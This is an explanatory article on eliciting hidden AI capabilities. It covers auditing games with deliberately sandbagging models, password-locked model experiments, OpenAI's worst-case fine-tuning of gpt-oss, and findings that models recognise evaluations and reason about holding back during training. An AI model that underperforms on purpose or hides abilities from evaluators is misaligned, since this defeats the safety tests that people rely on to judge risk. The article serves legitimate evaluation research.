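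A model called Cedar imitated a weaker model on many tasks, while another, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer-security puzzles. The other three models were harmless, but some had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that made them look suspicious.

The second team first relied heavily on prompting and classified only one of the five models correctly. Some harmless models improved more than Cedar when the prompt changed, occasionally after irrelevant text such as a Bible verse. An improvement after a new prompt therefore shows that the old score understated the model's ability, but not that anyone hid the ability.

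The team was then allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model, fully restored Cedar's performance. It would have done the same for Oak, but the team ran out of time to train models on tasks that required tools. They classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because a harmless model had also gained 10 points on a science test.

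Some of these gains went beyond the hidden ability. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. On noughts and crosses, training on one winning game brought most models close to 100%. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen. A large gain from one example can therefore come from teaching a model something very narrow rather than from elicitation.

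Training Cedar on one task unlocked most of the others, as in Greenblatt and Roger's experiments, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the security puzzles. This is probably because Cedar's lock affected most of the tasks, so training on any of them weakened it. Oak's lock affected only the puzzles, so training on other tasks could leave it in place.

### Are hidden abilities a good model of latent ones?

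A deliberate lock may be easier to undo than a natural failure, because fine-tuning sometimes leaves an old ability intact under a thin wrapper, and the ability then returns quickly. To test whether this explained their results, Greenblatt and Roger trained small models with 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to strings of numbers. Some models learned the full task before the lock, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small, so the wrapper doesn't fully explain the results.

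Greenblatt and Roger's strong models had also been trained specifically for the tasks, so they had already learned the behaviour that needed to be recovered. An ordinary base model may have the necessary knowledge but never have been trained to use it in that way. Greenblatt and Roger therefore consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate sandbagging.

Some latent abilities may be easier to bring out than deliberately hidden ones, because nothing is suppressing them. For example, a base model that continues an exam question with another question has not been trained to give wrong answers, so a small change to the prompt may be enough to make it answer correctly.

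Whether a method can recover a hidden ability also depends on how the ability came to be hidden. Le and colleagues found that the direction that unlocked a fine-tuned model was nearly unrelated to the one that worked when a prompt told the model to answer wrongly. Applying the second direction to models locked by fine-tuning recovered almost none of the hidden ability. A method that works on one kind of hidden ability may therefore fail on another, including abilities that nobody hid deliberately.

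These experiments are therefore more useful for showing that a method is weak than for showing that it is strong. If a method can't find an ability that researchers deliberately hid, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is little evidence that the ability is absent. Success on the hidden ability makes such a failure better evidence of absence, but only to the extent that the two cases are alike.

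### Why evaluators do more than prompt

Developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before deciding how to release them and what safeguards to add. If they only ask the model questions, they may underestimate what someone with more time or skill could get from it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how large the difference could be. They reviewed improvements made after a model's original training, including better prompts, fine-tuning and access to tools, and estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gains. Most improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.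 Not all of these gains came from eliciting abilities the model already had, because tools such as a web browser give it new information.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that on some tasks requiring a series of actions, the elicitation method made more difference than the model version. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the testers obtained it, and two developers' results may not be comparable.

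### OpenAI's worst-case test

The question is most urgent for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted to estimate what a skilled attacker with a lot of computing power could achieve, since earlier releases had mostly reported how often the unmodified model refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

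Fine-tuning produced clear gains in biology. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned model beat the human expert baseline. Most of that ability was probably latent, since a refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to web browsing and the removal of refusals. The tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training for that skill.

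In cybersecurity, the tuned model improved only slightly on professional-level puzzles, and the gain could be due to chance. Without hints, it completed none of the exercises on simulated computer networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early on promising approaches. Three other methods, including fine-tuning on successful solutions, added no more than four points.

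Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model performed below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level, even after fine-tuning. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model.

The test may have understated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and further training could restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. They also compared the tuned gpt-oss with other open models they had not tuned, which probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

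Their estimate also reflects the methods available in 2025. Better methods may bring out more capabilities from the same parameters, and OpenAI can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and add safeguards if necessary.

### How much margin to leave

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions needed for a test of this kind to put an upper limit on a model's ability. A model that underperforms on the test tasks must also underperform on some of the training tasks, or training can't correct it. If a model underperforms on only one of ten dangerous tasks and the developer trains it on a random five, there is a 50% chance that training won't include that task. Oak is an example of this problem.

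The training must also reward better performance than the model normally shows. Training a model to imitate people may not do this if the model works best in a different way. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants, so learning to work like a person could make the agents perform worse.

Redwood Research does not require perfect elicitation, provided that developers leave a safety margin for what it misses. Results from locked models could help developers set that margin. Suppose a model scores 10% with a plain prompt and 45% after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning recovers 90% of the hidden ability, the model's full ability is about 49%, but if it recovers only half, the full ability is 80%. Results on circuit-broken models vary widely, so a developer would need a good reason to assume the 90% rate.

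The margin is harder to choose when models can recognise tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that recognises a test may still perform normally on it, but Jang and colleagues found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back during reinforcement learning when they had enough information about their training.

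Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the evaluation tasks themselves to remove any sandbagging, because this is easier than proving that a model is sandbagging. Such training may also teach the model something new, which would be a serious flaw in a claim about latent ability. The flaw is more tolerable in a safety test because it leads evaluators to overestimate the model's ability rather than underestimate it.
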